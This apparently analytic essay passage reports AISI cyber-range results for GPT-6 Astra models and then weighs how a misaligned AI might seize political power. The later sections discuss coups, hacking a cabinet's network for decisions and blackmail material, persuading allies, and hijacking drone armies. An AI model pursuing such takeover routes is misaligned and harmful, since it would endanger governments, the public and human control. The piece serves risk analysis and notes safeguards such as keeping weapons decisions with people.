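In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI built earlier test networks with a weak path for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) says that Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) adds that reviewers had checked the security of its design.

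Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier test networks. Progress has been quick. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier network with weak defences, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

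Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. But the models still succeeded by understanding software, and there were no employees to deceive.

Real targets are harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware, where it solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. Neither it nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any in the top category, "Elite". According to Constantin, AISI nevertheless said its own results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI applies that label to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets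 when given only a general goal.

Attackers have also started to use AI outside laboratories. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. These attacks exploited no new weaknesses, but AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which mostly hurts organizations that neglect basic security.

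Defenders find it harder to use AI in the same way. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the centre, has quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems." By Martin's account, Chismon argues that attackers get a clear signal when an attack works, which suits automated tools, while defenders often can't tell whether a measure has helped. A bad patch can also shut down the business it was meant to protect, so someone has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. Even in computer security, then, the side that has to deal with an organization of people moves more slowly.

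### What politics and war require

A misaligned AI that wanted to govern a country would have the defenders' difficulty on a much larger scale. It would need officials to carry out its orders and soldiers who didn't turn on it, or machines that could replace both, because no one can reliably make a population obey just by sending it a message.

A misaligned AI would also get little practice. The program that beat KataGo could play the same opponent thousands of times. Barak and Edelman point out that a player can return a game to an earlier position and try another move, which isn't possible in the real world. An AI that failed to start a coup couldn't go back and try a different general, and the government would be more careful the second time.

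The cost of knowledge differs in the same way. The US Army may have spent $800 million on its Human Terrain teams, which gave it a few hundred researchers. At $168 per network, the same money would buy almost five million attacks like the one on Zero Energy.

An AI skilled with computers could still gain political knowledge by hacking. It could break into a cabinet's network to learn what ministers had decided, and might also find material for blackmail. Hacking could therefore reveal where people are and what they plan, the kinds of knowledge a language model lacks most. But such knowledge may not be enough to bring down a government, as Israel found in Iran.

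A human government that lacks force can sometimes make up for it by finding allies, as Cortés did. For an AI without robots or weapons of its own, understanding people would probably matter most in finding allies. It would have to work out who resented whom and what each wanted, then make promises they believed. Ordinary skill might be enough, since mediocre politicians build coalitions all the time. But these politicians usually have something their allies can see and trust, such as an army, a party or a record in office. An AI that lacked these might need to be unusually persuasive.

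How long this difference between networks and politics lasts depends partly on what people connect to computers. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to put AIs in charge of many vehicles, robots and military drones because it will be profitable or useful. If an army consisted mostly of drones, an attacker could use a flaw in their software to take control of the army without persuading any soldiers. Governments can prevent some of this by keeping important weapons off shared networks and leaving the decision to fire with people, who are slower than software and sometimes refuse to fire.
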